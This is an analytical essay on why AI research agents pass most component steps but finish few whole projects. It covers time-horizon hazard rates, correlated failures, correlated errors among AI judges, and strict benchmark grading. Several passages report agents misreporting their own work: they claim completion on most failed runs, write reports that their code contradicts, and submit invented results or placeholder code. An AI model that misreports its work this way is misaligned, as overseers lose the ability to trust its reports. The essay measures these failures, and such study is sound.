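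The average falls by 23% from 1 hour to 2 hours, but by only about 8% per hour from 4 hours to 8 hours. The hazard doesn't decline in any task, but it appears to if you look only at the last column. This is because the hard tasks have almost all failed by the 4-hour mark, so the rest of the curve describes the easy ones.

Ord warns of this effect in a footnote to his 2025 paper, and METR's data show how large the differences between tasks are. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

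Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that some mixture of constant-hazard tasks can exactly produce a log-logistic curve with β of 1 or less. Tasks with a rising hazard can produce it too, if they vary enough in difficulty. In Zhao's model, the curve therefore shows only that k within a task is at least β. A Weibull fit such as Hamilton's also gives only a lower limit, so a fitted k of 0.6 is compatible with a true within-task k of 0.6, 1 or 2. When Zhao simulated tasks that varied in difficulty but each had a constant hazard, the fitted k was 0.53, close to the values that had persuaded Ord.

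### What repeated runs add

Zhao resolves this ambiguity by checking whether several runs of the same task agree. More tasks of the same kind would not help, because even a perfectly measured curve would have the same ambiguity.

Suppose an agent succeeds half the time at one-hour tasks. If each run of every task has an independent 50% chance of success, two runs of the same task both succeed 25% of the time. If the agent always solves half the tasks and never solves the other half, both runs succeed 50% of the time. How often both runs succeed therefore shows how much the agent's chance of success varies between tasks, which can't be seen from the average over single runs.

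We can get from there to the hazard by comparing two runs of a one-hour task with one run of a two-hour task of the same kind. If the hazard is constant, both involve the same total risk, so the rate of succeeding twice at one hour should equal the rate of succeeding once at two hours. In the table above, both rates are 45.2%, the average of 0.917² and 0.25².

If the hazard falls over time, failure is less likely in the second hour than in the first, so one two-hour run succeeds more often than two one-hour runs both do. A single run must then last more than two hours to fail as often as the pair. If the hazard rises, a run shorter than two hours is enough. Zhao estimates this stretch factor, the length of the single run divided by the length of each run in the pair. It is 2 for a constant hazard and 2^(1/k) for a Weibull hazard with shape parameter k.

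Zhao applied the method to METR's published runs, about 42,000 from the original suite and 24,000 from Time Horizon 1.1. The suites share 155 tasks, so they are not independent tests. No model's 95% interval lay entirely above 2, so the runs give no evidence that hazards fall within tasks, though they don't rule it out.

For the strongest models, the results suggest a rising hazard. In the original suite, all five models with horizons of at least 100 minutes had intervals for the factor entirely below 2, the value expected under a constant hazard. GPT-5's estimated factor was 1.23, so two runs of a one-hour task both succeeded about as often as one run of a 74-minute task. Zhao also cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría of the task length at which four runs all succeed half the time. That length was on average about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary horizon, whereas a constant hazard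 would make it 4 times shorter.

The results are less stable on the newer suite. In the main analysis, nine of its ten strongest models had intervals below 2, but none did when Zhao kept only the tasks that people had completed and timed.

These results depend on assumptions that the data can't confirm. One is that runs of the same task are independent once the task's difficulty is accounted for. If a server fault spoils a whole batch of runs, their outcomes match for a reason unrelated to the task, and the hazard wrongly seems to rise. The figures above for the five older models come from pairs of runs in different batches, which avoids this problem but doesn't rule out causes that affect every batch. Zhao also assumes that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, that METR's choice of which tasks to rerun doesn't distort the comparison, and that METR's log-logistic curve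 is the right one.

The largest assumption in Zhao's comparison is that a one-hour task can be treated as the first hour of a two-hour task, but METR's agents never attempt the same task at two lengths. Without this assumption, a stretch factor below 2 might only mean that a task that takes a person twice as long is usually more than twice as hard for an agent, with no change in the hazard as the work proceeds. To distinguish this from a changing hazard, testers would have to cut a task off at several points and run each version repeatedly.

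Zhao's mathematical argument is enough to show that Hamilton's fit can't establish a falling hazard within tasks. Zhao's further claim that the hazard rises depends on evidence that is suggestive at best.

### From short tests to a long project

Suppose an agent succeeds at 90% of one-hour tasks, and the duplicates project would take a person 40 hours. With a constant hazard, its chance of finishing the project is 0.9⁴⁰, or 1.5%. Weibull curves that fit the short tests equally well give 38% with k = 0.6 and less than 1 in 5,000 with k = 1.2.

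Which figure to use depends on the forecast. The curve across tasks is the right tool for predicting what share of 40-hour tasks an agent will complete, if those tasks resemble METR's. The curve mixes easy and hard tasks, which is fine because the forecast covers a similar mix. But the curve has to extend to 40 hours, far beyond the 16 hours at which METR stopped trusting its 1.1 suite.

To forecast success on a particular project, a forecaster needs to know whether it is easy or hard. In the example of easy and hard tasks, the agent completes 25% of 8-hour tasks, but its chance on any given 8-hour task is either 50% or almost zero. The forecaster could find out which by running the agent ten times on a one-hour piece of the project. The agent would succeed about nine times if the project is easy and two or three times if it is hard. Running the agent once on each of ten different one-hour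 tasks would only measure its average success rate across tasks. Even ten runs on the same piece are weak evidence about the later hours if the hazard changes along the way.

The component rates have the same ambiguity. A rate of 0.70 for analysis could mean that the system analyses any dataset correctly seven times in ten, or that it always succeeds on seven datasets in ten and always fails on the other three. Repeating an analysis can help only if the system's failures on the same dataset vary between attempts.

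### Human time and the number of steps

Task length is measured in steps in the chain formula but in human minutes in the time horizon. The two measures correspond only if each minute of human work has about the same number of steps in which an agent could fail. In the duplicates project, an hour of watching a training run may involve one decision, while an hour of debugging the filter may involve fifty.

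Agents also divide work differently from people. METR observes that they often take fewer actions, because they can write a program in one go that a person would build up in several rounds. Ord points out that AI systems can quickly do some rote mathematics that would take a person an extremely long time, but fail at some spatial puzzles that people solve very quickly.

How long a task takes a person also depends on how well they know the project. When Kwa and colleagues took tasks from METR's own software projects, outside contractors needed 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The agents did as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would predict. Most researchers work on projects they know well, so a horizon of eight contractor hours may correspond to an hour or two of their own work.

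Two tasks with the same number of steps and the same human time can also differ greatly in how much the later steps depend on the earlier ones. METR wouldn't count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could solve them separately. In its typical long task, such as debugging a complex system, each fix reveals a problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

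Finally, METR built the 1.1 suite from self-contained tasks with clear goals that a program can grade. Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on "messier" tasks than on tidy ones of the same length. A commentator's essay, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that horizons on real research work inside OpenAI have grown much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. A program can check the filter but not a decision about whether the duplicates result is worth believing, even if each takes an hour.

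## When failures are not independent

The multiplicative model assumes that failures are independent, but in research they can be correlated in three ways. The steps of one project may fail together, as when an agent misunderstands what counts as a duplicate, writes the wrong filter and then misreads the results. Repeated runs of one task may fail together because the task is too hard for the agent. And a reviewing model may overlook the same mistake that the working model made. For given success rates, correlated failures leave more projects free of failure but make reruns and reviews less useful.

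### The range that component scores allow

Suppose a project needs n steps with success rates s₁ to sₙ, and we know nothing about how the failures are related. The chance that all the steps succeed must then lie within the *Fréchet bounds*:

max(0, 1 − [(1 − s₁) + … + (1 − sₙ)]) ≤ P(all succeed) ≤ min(s₁, …, sₙ)

The lower bound applies when the failures are spread over as many projects as possible, and the upper bound when they fall on the same projects as often as possible. For the duplicates project, the bounds are 0.15 and 0.70. These are also the two extremes consistent with its step completion rate, so knowing all six rates separately doesn't narrow the range.

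The upper bound is the weakest-link model, and the multiplicative figure of 0.39 is only one of many possible values between the bounds.

Values below 0.39 require failures to occur together less often than they would if they were independent. This could happen if an agent has a fixed budget and extra care over the design leaves less time for the analysis, so that it seldom gets both wrong. The opposite seems more likely in practice, since one model does all the work and some projects are harder than others at every stage.

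With more steps, the bounds soon become too wide to be useful. For twenty steps at 0.95 each, they are 0 and 0.95, and the product is 0.36. Testing steps together narrows them. If design and analysis succeed together in 62% of projects, we can treat the pair as one stage with a rate of 0.62, and the range for the duplicates project shrinks to between 0.27 and 0.62.

### Projects that suit the system and projects that don't

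Suppose a project has ten necessary steps, and a system completes 70% of steps on average. If the failures are independent, it finishes 0.70¹⁰ of its projects, or 2.8%.

Now suppose that half the projects suit the system. It completes each step with probability 0.95 in those projects and 0.45 in the others, so the average is still 0.70. The system finishes 60% of the projects that suit it (0.95¹⁰) and almost none of the others (0.45¹⁰). Overall, it finishes about 30%, more than ten times the previous full completion rate.

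If half of ten-step projects have a 0.95 success rate per step and the other half have 0.45, more projects succeed overall than if all of them had the average rate of 0.70. At 0.70, only 2.8% of projects succeed, so reducing the rate to 0.45 lowers that figure by at most 2.8 percentage points, while increasing it to 0.95 adds 57. The relative difference is larger with twenty steps, where 18% of projects succeed with the split rates and 0.08% with the uniform rate.

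Steps don't need to be strongly related to produce this. In the example, the correlation between success at any two steps is only 0.30, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means they always succeed or fail together. The correlation doesn't determine the full completion rate either. Suppose instead that the system fails at every step in 11% of projects and completes each step with probability 0.79 in the rest. The average success rate per step is still about 0.70 and the correlation is still about 0.30, but the system finishes only about 8% of its projects.

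A forecaster needs to know how failures are spread across projects as well as how strongly they are correlated. A few disastrous projects do little to raise the success rate of the others, but a large group of projects that the system handles very well matters much more.

### Common causes

A single event can ruin every step at once. Rausand and Lundteigen's *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* describes what engineers call *common-cause failures* as multiple failures with one shared cause, and warns that they can defeat redundancy. The nuclear industry developed much of the theory, because one flood can stop all of a reactor's backup pumps.

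The *beta-factor model* is the simplest way to calculate the effect. Each component fails with probability q. A fraction β of that probability comes from a shared cause that disables every component, and the rest comes from causes that affect one component at a time. (This β has nothing to do with the slope of METR's curve.) For n components:

u = (1 − β)q / (1 − βq)

P(every component works) = (1 − βq) × (1 − u)ⁿ

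P(every component fails) = βq + (1 − βq) × uⁿ

Here u is the chance that a component fails for a reason of its own when the shared cause is absent. A project with ten necessary steps needs every component to work. A team that has three attempts at a step, and a reliable way to recognise a good one, fails at that step only if every attempt fails. The table gives the results for both cases at a failure rate of 10%.

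| Share of failures from the common cause (β) | Ten necessary steps all succeed | Three attempts at one step all fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35% | 0.1% |
| 0.2 | 42% | 2.1% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 5.0% |
| 1 | 90% | 10% |

When a fifth of failures come from the common cause, the chain succeeds slightly more often than if failures were independent, but all three attempts fail about twenty times as often. Further attempts hardly help, because 2% of the time the common cause alone makes all of them fail.

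The chain does better only because the table holds each step's failure rate at 10%. A new shared cause that adds to the existing failures makes the chain worse. The comparison is useful to someone who already has component scores and wants to know what they imply for whole projects.

In a research agent, a misread instruction can cause several failures at once. If the agent takes "near-duplicates" to mean exact copies, its design, filter and report will all address the wrong question. A false belief about the dataset can have the same effect. Suppose the agent believes that every distinct text has exactly one identifier. Its filter removes repeated identifiers but leaves in copies that have different ones. Its test of the filter then counts identifiers and finds no repeats, and its report describes the data as clean.

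Errors of this kind are hard to notice from inside the project because the stages are consistent with one another. A mistake in the code alone might produce a result that looks odd during analysis, but if the same false belief shaped both the code and the analysis, the result may look reasonable.

Nobody seems to have measured β for the steps of a research project. The model is also crude, since it assumes the shared cause always disables every step. A misunderstanding about duplicates would spoil the filter but probably not stop the training runs from finishing.

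### Repeated runs that agree

METR's repeated runs give some evidence about whether attempts at the same task succeed or fail independently. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) counted how often all of a system's runs on a task had the same outcome, using results for 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks. If runs were independent, and a system's chance of success depended only on how long the task takes a person, about 60% of these sets of runs would be unanimous, but 83% were. Some agreement is expected because even independent runs usually agree on tasks that are very easy or very hard for the system.

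This doesn't necessarily mean that one run influences another, since tasks of the same length vary greatly in difficulty for an AI system. Zhao, whose method relies on the same agreement, found no clear sign that runs launched together agree more than runs launched at different times, though the test would often miss a modest effect. Nguyen and Fithian's preferred statistical model gives each task its own difficulty. It also allows for some extra correlation between one system's runs, because a task may suit a particular system unusually well or badly.

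For someone deciding whether to rerun a failed step, the reason for the agreement matters less than its strength. If two attempts at analysis in the duplicates project have a correlation of r, the chance of at least one correct analysis is

1 − [0.30² + r × 0.70 × 0.30]

If the correlation r between the outcomes of two attempts is 0.5, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 0.81, against 0.91 for independent attempts. After a failed first attempt, the second succeeds only 35% of the time, although the average success rate is 70%. Even if something reliably picks out the correct analysis, the success rate for the whole project rises only to 0.446, instead of 0.504.

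If the attempts keep failing because the agent misreads the same instruction, the useful change is to rewrite that instruction or use a different model.

### Different models with the same errors

Using a different model helps less if models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer.

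| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did accurate models, even when they had different developers and designs. Random guessing is a low baseline for agreement, because one wrong option is often more tempting than the others and might attract people too. The figures measure how often two models agree when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong.

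Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers as the key for marking the others. Each marking model gave too much credit to less accurate models, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. It gave too little credit to more accurate models, because it rejected their correct answers to questions it had got wrong. A reviewer of research also sees the argument for an answer, so it may do better. But if it makes the same mistake about the dataset as the researcher, the argument will look sound.

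### Nine judges and two votes

Developers often respond to unreliable judging by asking several models to vote. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judges read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. The reference answer for each pair was the majority choice of 100 people.

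Kohli measured the correlation r between the errors of each pair of judges, then converted the average into an *effective sample size*, the number of independent judges whose average vote would vary as much as the panel's:

effective judges = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

The nine judges have an average correlation of r = 0.391, which makes them equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise this number above 1/r, or about 2.6. The corresponding figure for human annotators was 5.8.

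All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items; independent errors would produce fewer than one. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, while Kohli's simulation of independent judges, which kept each judge's error pattern and allowed for how much people disagreed about an item, predicted about 94%. The best single judge scored 71.8%, and on two other collections of sentences the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 points. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between actual and predicted accuracy, even with access to the reference answers.

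Even when all nine judges gave the same answer, it was right only 91% of the time, whereas the model that assumed independent errors implied 99.99%. Some of these errors may be defensible, though. Kohli chose equal numbers of items on which the 100 people disagreed a little, moderately and a lot, so a judge could be marked wrong for sharing the view of a large minority.

### Newer judges

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested more recent models: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. Each judge chose the better answer in 400 pairs from RewardBench, a benchmark for models that judge answers, and was right 91% to 93% of the time. But when one judge was wrong, another was also wrong 64% of the time, which is 7.7 times its usual error rate. The correlation between their errors was 0.56, so the three judges were equivalent to 1.41 independent ones.

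If a working model and its reviewer were related in the same way, the reviewer's overall accuracy would be misleading. Thirty of every 100 analyses in the duplicates project are wrong. A reviewer with an 8% error rate should let two or three of them pass, but one that errs on 64% of the analyses the working model gets wrong would let 19 pass. This is an extrapolation, because the models in Hossain and colleagues' study judged answers from other systems, not from each other.

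The ratio of 7.7 depends on how often the judges are wrong. On a second set of 300 pairs, about safety, the three judges were wrong about 29% of the time and the ratio was only 2.5. It could not have been higher than about 3.4, because a judge can't be wrong more than 100% of the time, and 100% is about 3.4 times 29%. The correlation was 0.60, slightly higher than on RewardBench, so the smaller ratio doesn't mean that the judges were more independent.

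Wrong reference labels are a more serious worry. If the benchmark marks the worse answer as the better one, accurate judges will appear to fail together. Suppose 3% of the labels are wrong and the judges otherwise make independent errors 5.5% of the time. Each judge will then appear wrong about 8% of the time overall, and about four and a half times that often when another judge appears wrong. Hossain and colleagues found that flipping up to 10% of labels at random made little difference to the correlations among ten older judges. But those judges were wrong on more than a third of the pairs, so a few bad labels affected their results much less than they would affect those of judges with very few errors.

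Shared difficulty may also explain some of the correlation. When Hossain and colleagues adjusted for how difficult each pair was for the older, weaker models, the average correlation among six frontier judges (these three and three Gemini models) stayed at 0.47. It fell to 0.28 when they adjusted for how difficult each pair was for the other frontier judges. Some pairs therefore seem to mislead strong models in particular, or to have wrong labels that only strong models are accurate enough to contradict.

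Adding judges to make a panel's errors more independent helps only if those judges are also accurate enough. Six frontier judges were equivalent to 1.88 independent ones, and adding five older, weaker models raised this to 3.83. But the majority vote of this mixed panel was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three newest models alone.

### One checker and many attempts

A single checker can also make the same error on every attempt at a problem. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, had a small language model answer each of 24,998 mathematics problems eight times, then marked the answers with rule-based programs. Marking errors on answers to the same problem had a correlation of 0.53, so eight markings were equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones.

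The correlation between errors was above 0.6 for intervals and square roots, which can be written in several equivalent ways, and close to zero for answers with units. If a program rejects a correct interval because of its notation, seven more attempts in the same notation won't help. Xin warns that the overall correlation also reflects differences in difficulty between problems, so it doesn't show that the errors would still be related if every problem were equally hard to mark.

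### Measuring dependence between research steps

None of these experiments tested whether an agent that fails at designing a project is also more likely to fail at its analysis. Most used questions with two or three possible verdicts, or a short list of answers, so models that were wrong together often had to give the same wrong answer. A research step can go wrong in many ways, so two models that both fail at an analysis may reach different conclusions, and the disagreement would at least alert someone. But the steps of a project usually share one model and one record of earlier work, so an early misreading can affect everything after it. Failures at different steps may therefore be more closely related than the failures of separate judges.

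A direct test would give an agent every stage of the same set of projects, with sound inputs at each stage, and record which stages fail in which projects. Sound inputs would keep errors in one stage from causing failures in the next, so any remaining correlation between failures would come from the project or the agent. With 40 projects, the standard error of a correlation between two stages would be about 0.16, and a true correlation of 0.30 would be hard to distinguish from zero. With 100 projects, the standard error would be about 0.10. The testers should also publish the number of failed stages in each project, because an agent with a 70% success rate on each of ten stages and a correlation of 0.30 between them could finish 8% of projects or 30%.

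## Agents that complete most steps but few whole projects

The 40 projects in E2E-Bench-Hard, AstaBench's hardest set, start from a research idea and end with working code and a written report. Li and colleagues describe a typical project in which the agent has to find or build the datasets, implement the proposed method and the baselines, run controlled experiments, compute the required metrics, and test the differences for statistical significance. The agent then has to run an ablation or sensitivity analysis, examine the errors, and write a report that agrees with its code and data.

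The best agents of 2025 completed up to about 70% of the steps. Ai2, which built the suite, reports in its *AstaBench update* (2026) that the best agent completed only 3% of the projects, presumably one of the 40. Bragg and colleagues report 1%, perhaps because they also counted the suite's easier projects.

Four things could explain why agents complete most steps but few whole projects. Failures may simply add up, since a moderate chance of failure at each of many steps leaves few projects without a failure. The rubric may fail good projects over details. Projects may need skills that the component tests leave out. Or agents may do a step worse inside a project than when they do it alone.

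### The arithmetic of requiring every step

Bragg and colleagues explain the gap by multiplying the success rates of the individual steps. They assume about ten steps per project and a 70% chance of success at each, as in the previous section's example. An agent would then have a 2.8% chance of finishing a project, or would finish about 1.1 projects in 40 on average, and the best agent seems to have finished one.

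This match is weaker evidence than it looks. One success in 40 is compatible with any true rate from about 0.1% to 13%. The prediction is also uncertain. It falls to 1.1% with 12.7 items per project, the average for these rubrics, and it falls if some steps are much harder than others. An agent that succeeds 95% of the time at five steps and 45% at the other five averages 70%, but its predicted chance of completing all ten is 1.4%.

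The result rules out a strong form of the clustering described in the previous section. If half the projects had suited the agent very well, it would have finished about 12 of the 40 with the same step completion rate. In the milder case, where the agent fails at everything in 11% of projects, it would have finished about three, and 40 projects are too few to reliably distinguish three from one. The product rule is also close for Qiushi Engine, an entry from September 2026 that met 82% of the items. It predicts three complete projects, and the agent finished four.

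Multiplication seems to be enough to get from AstaBench's step success rate to its project completion rate, but this doesn't show whether scores on components tested separately would also predict project completion. The 70% comes from steps that agents attempted inside whole projects, so it already includes any harm from their own earlier mistakes. If an agent could complete 90% of the same steps with good inputs, but lost 20 points by working from its own outputs, the product rule would fit just as well.

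### Strict grading

A full completion rate also depends on the judge's accuracy. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026), a survey of research benchmarks, notes that when humans checked 50 of AstaBench's rubric scores, 92% were correct. If a judge had an independent 8% chance of wrongly rejecting each item in a flawless ten-item project, it would accept all ten items only 43% of the time. However, some of the judge's mistakes may favour the agent, and 50 scores is a small sample.

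Two results support strict scoring. In 16% of AstaBench's assessments, the agent's report appeared to satisfy the item, but its code or files contradicted the report. Faker, a control agent that runs no experiments, gets credit for some steps but never completes a project.

The effect of a strict standard is easier to see in a larger benchmark, *FrontierChallenge* (Su, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which tested twelve models on 97 scientific workflows. In one workflow, the agent receives 18 microscope images of cells closing a wound. It has to measure the uncovered area in each image, calculate how far the cells have moved after 12 and 24 hours, and compare the experimental group with the control group. It must submit a script, two tables, two plots and a report. Each task specifies the question, the data and the required files, so the agent doesn't have to decide what to study.

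A grading program written for each task checks the files, the numbers and whether they agree with each other, and gives a score out of 100. Only a score of at least 99.9 counts as a pass. GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's Codex scaffold, had the highest average score, 87.9, and passed 20 of the 97 tasks (20.6%). Grok 4.6, running in Anthropic's Claude Code scaffold, passed the same number, and Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 passed 17 each. (The company behind the benchmark also entered its own model. *Apodex 1.1* (2026) reports that it passed 12.4%, so the tasks don't seem to favour it.)

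In the results by field, average scores are a poor guide to pass rates. The model with the best average in a row may not have the best pass rate.

| Field | Tasks | Best average score | Best pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum chemistry | 20 | 91.7 | 60% |
| Molecular dynamics | 16 | 93.7 | 38% |
| Life science | 10 | 76.8 | 20% |
| Materials characterization | 22 | 88.1 | 9% |
| Analytical chemistry | 23 | 87.6 | 4% |
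| Electrochemistry and environment | 6 | 94.9 | 0% |

In quantum chemistry, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 91.7 and passed 55% of the tasks, so its failed submissions averaged about 82. In electrochemistry and environment, the best model averaged 94.9 but passed no tasks, because it lost at least a fraction of a point on each one. That zero pass rate is imprecise because it comes from only six tasks, but analytical chemistry has the same pattern across 23 tasks.

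In analytical chemistry, 95% of failed submissions fell short on criteria graded by a language model, compared with 43% in quantum chemistry. The model marks each of these criteria three times and the grader averages the marks, so an otherwise perfect submission that loses one point in one round scores 99.67 and fails. Some of these failures may therefore reflect minor flaws. Others are probably serious, since a submission might lose five points for a wrong statistical test that reverses its conclusion. The 20.6% pass rate probably understates how often the work was usable, while the score of 87.9 overstates it.

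The agents' own reports are little help in telling finished tasks from unfinished ones. In 970 runs with Claude Code, the agent claimed completion at the end of 76% of the failed runs and 90% of the successful ones. Of the runs with such a claim, 14.5% had passed, barely more than the 12.5% for all runs.

Su and colleagues also had a panel of language models grade the agents' process on six qualities, such as use of evidence, tool handling and error correction. These grades are similar to component scores, except that they come from the same runs as the pass rates. Across 12 combinations of model and scaffold, the grades had a correlation of 0.83 with the pass rate, so they are a good guide to which agents do better, though they predict poorly how many tasks an agent will finish. Claude Opus 5 had the highest grade on all six qualities, and 3.77 out of 4 overall, but it failed 80 of the 97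 tasks.

*scBench-Long* (2026), a set of long analyses in single-cell biology, is similarly strict. A run passes only if it recovers the graded answer exactly, and the best combination of model and scaffold passed 16 of 63 runs.

### Skills that the component tests leave out

In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) gave agents only one number to beat, so a long rubric can't explain a failure. They chose five papers that major conferences had singled out in 2025 and removed each paper's new method from its code, but kept the datasets, older methods and scoring scripts. The agent had to invent its own method and beat the older ones, using one graphics processor (GPU) for up to 24 hours.

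An agent built on GPT-5 made three attempts at each task, for 15 runs in total. It beat the older methods in only one run, by 11.5%, and in that run it also beat the method published in the paper. Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5.2 in Codex were similarly unreliable. All three models date from 2025, so newer ones may well do better.

The GPT-5 agent completed 26.5% of the sub-tasks on average. A sub-task is usually another dataset or setting on which to test the method, rather than a step in the project, and it counts as complete if the agent produces valid results, however poor. The agent therefore often failed to finish its experiments, although Garikaparthi and colleagues had prepared the software for it. They describe impatience, poor use of time, overconfidence in weak ideas, and trouble running experiments in parallel. Coding tests don't measure most of these problems, or whether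 an agent can find a new method that works.

Ai2's April 2026 results also suggest that something is missing from the component tests. Ai2 ran six newer models in the ReAct scaffold. GPT-5.5 scored highest on code and execution and on data analysis, and narrowly beat the best Claude model on literature understanding. But Claude Opus 4.7 led on end-to-end discovery by enough to rank first overall, with 58.0 against 52.9.

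A Claude model judges the end-to-end projects, which is a reason for caution because Kim and colleagues found that models give too much credit to answers like their own. Ai2 also replaced the old judge because its provider withdrew it, and the new judge is stricter about invented results and placeholder code. Ai2 re-scored the earlier entries on its leaderboard, so comparisons there are fair, but the end-to-end scores in the 2025 paper come from the more lenient old judge.

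Two other comparisons avoid the problem of a judge that might favour its own family. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 10.2 points higher than Claude Opus 4.6 on end-to-end discovery but slightly lower on code and execution. In the 2025 results, the same model, GPT-5, ran in both ReAct and Smolagents Coder, an agent that acts by writing code:

| Scaffold, with GPT-5 | Literature | Code | Data analysis | End-to-end |
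|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 54.6 | 55.0 | 30.5 | 36.1 |
| Smolagents Coder | 46.0 | 30.9 | 26.7 | 46.5 |

ReAct scores higher on all three components but lower on whole projects. The additive, weakest-link and multiplicative models can't produce this order, because in each of them a system that scores higher on every component can't score lower overall. Unless the ten-point difference is noise, the end-to-end projects measure something that the three component categories don't.

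Persistence may be part of the explanation. On the end-to-end projects, Opus 4.7 took 54% more steps than Opus 4.6 and cost 65% more. Short component tests end before persistence matters much.

### Two unpublished questions

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) asked experts to judge the finished work instead of using a detailed rubric. They gave an agent the central question of a paper that was not yet public, then had the paper's authors review the agent's answer as they would a conference submission. They call this a *shadow evaluation*. The agent can't look up the answer, and the reviewers have spent months on the same question.

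The two papers were submissions to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine learning conference. The first, "Personas", studies whether changes to a language model's weights can be used to measure and control its personality traits. The second concerns TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. The goal is a detector that can warn, without knowing the right answers, when TabPFN has become less accurate on new data.

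For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on model use, a separate allowance of GPU time, its own virtual machine and web access. It ran in OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold, and could delegate work to other copies of the model. It could also get its drafts reviewed by one of these copies and by three outside AI reviewing tools. People intervened once to fix a fault in the scaffold, once to extend the deadline from five days to six, and once to ask for a more readable draft.

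| Grade from the original authors | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (of 6) | 2, reject | 1, strong reject |
| Reviewer's confidence (of 5) | 4 | 5 |

The TabPFN agent tested a few signals from inside the model, found that none of them worked, and concluded that no such signal could work. Its reviewer called this "proof by example". The Personas agent picked its five main traits by hand. It trained the model on text typical of each trait, then measured the trait mainly by counting words typical of it, which its reviewer considered potentially circular.

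The engineering went well. The agents reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired rented GPU machines that kept crashing. Before the experiment, 9 of 11 collaborators had predicted that an agent would get stuck in errors it couldn't resolve, but none did. The original authors also said the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own.

From the logs, Kirgis and colleagues identified five kinds of failure:

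1. Poor judgement of what a publishable result requires. The agents relied on small, synthetic or hand-picked datasets and presented weak negative results as findings.
2. Uncreative responses to flaws in the design. When reviews criticised the basis of the work, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims.
3. Failure to backtrack. The TabPFN agent rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours and didn't try a new one in the days that remained.
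4. Poor awareness of resources. Both agents finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.
5. Instruction drift, meaning that the agents gradually stopped following their instructions. Both papers exceeded the page limit, which would have been enough for the conference to reject them unread. The Personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five.

To check whether the scaffold had caused the failure, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. This agent had the opposite budget problem, spending all $3,000 in just over two days with nearly 100 hours left. Its experiments were again too small and its paper contributed nothing new, though it found and used a real dataset in which the data had shifted.

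Two cases are too few to establish a success rate, because an agent that succeeded half the time would fail both questions a quarter of the time. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they might have preferred their own approach. The agents had to produce a paper even if they had nothing worth publishing, which may have encouraged the negative results. The original authors had months and far more computing time, so the study doesn't show how a good researcher would have done in six days.

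Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some core team members were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. They have published the reviews. The specific faults in them, such as the page limit and the hand-picked traits, depend little on anyone's expectations.

### Missing skills or badly joined ones

If the engineering succeeded, the projects may have failed either because the agents combined their skills badly or because they lacked a skill. Some of the faults come from weakness in a commonly listed skill, experimental design. Using a circular measure is a design mistake, and a good test of experimental design could have found that weakness without a six-day project.

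Other faults involve abilities that rarely appear on such lists. Owen's six areas of research work have no separate entry for deciding when to abandon an approach, how to divide up six days, or whether a result is worth publishing. Testers could turn some of these into component tests, for example by showing an agent a half-finished project with a failing method and asking whether to continue. If agents did badly on that test, the gap between steps and whole projects would be due to a skill that the component scores had left out.

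The agents' use of reviews is the most likely example of a failure to combine skills. The AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human experts, including that the traits were hand-picked, and the agents could run new experiments. But the agents seldom used the objections to choose better experiments. Even this example is unclear, because the reviews mixed serious objections with many minor ones, and the agents may have been unable to tell which mattered.

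A cleaner test of whether an agent can join steps would take these decisions away from it. *BixBench3* (Koch, 2026) had 13 models repeat the analyses of 20 published studies in computational biology. The agent received each study's objective, a plan of the methods and the raw data, which averaged 67 gigabytes. Programs then compared its results with 138 published ones, such as tables of which genes are more active. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average score, 0.48, meaning that it reproduced about half the results in a typical study. Kimi K3 scored 0.47.

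Koch also reports success by depth of analysis. The average score across models was 0.30 on results that come directly from the raw data and 0.24 on results that need three or more stages. If each stage had an independent 30% chance of success, all three would succeed less than 3% of the time. Most failures therefore seem to happen at the first stage, and agents that get past it usually do well afterwards.

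This is evidence, though not strong evidence, against a large loss from joining steps. The averages combine good models with models that scored close to zero and fail at every depth. Results that need more stages may also be inherently easier or more tolerant of small errors. For instance, a list of affected biological pathways might be correct even if the table of genes behind it is slightly wrong.

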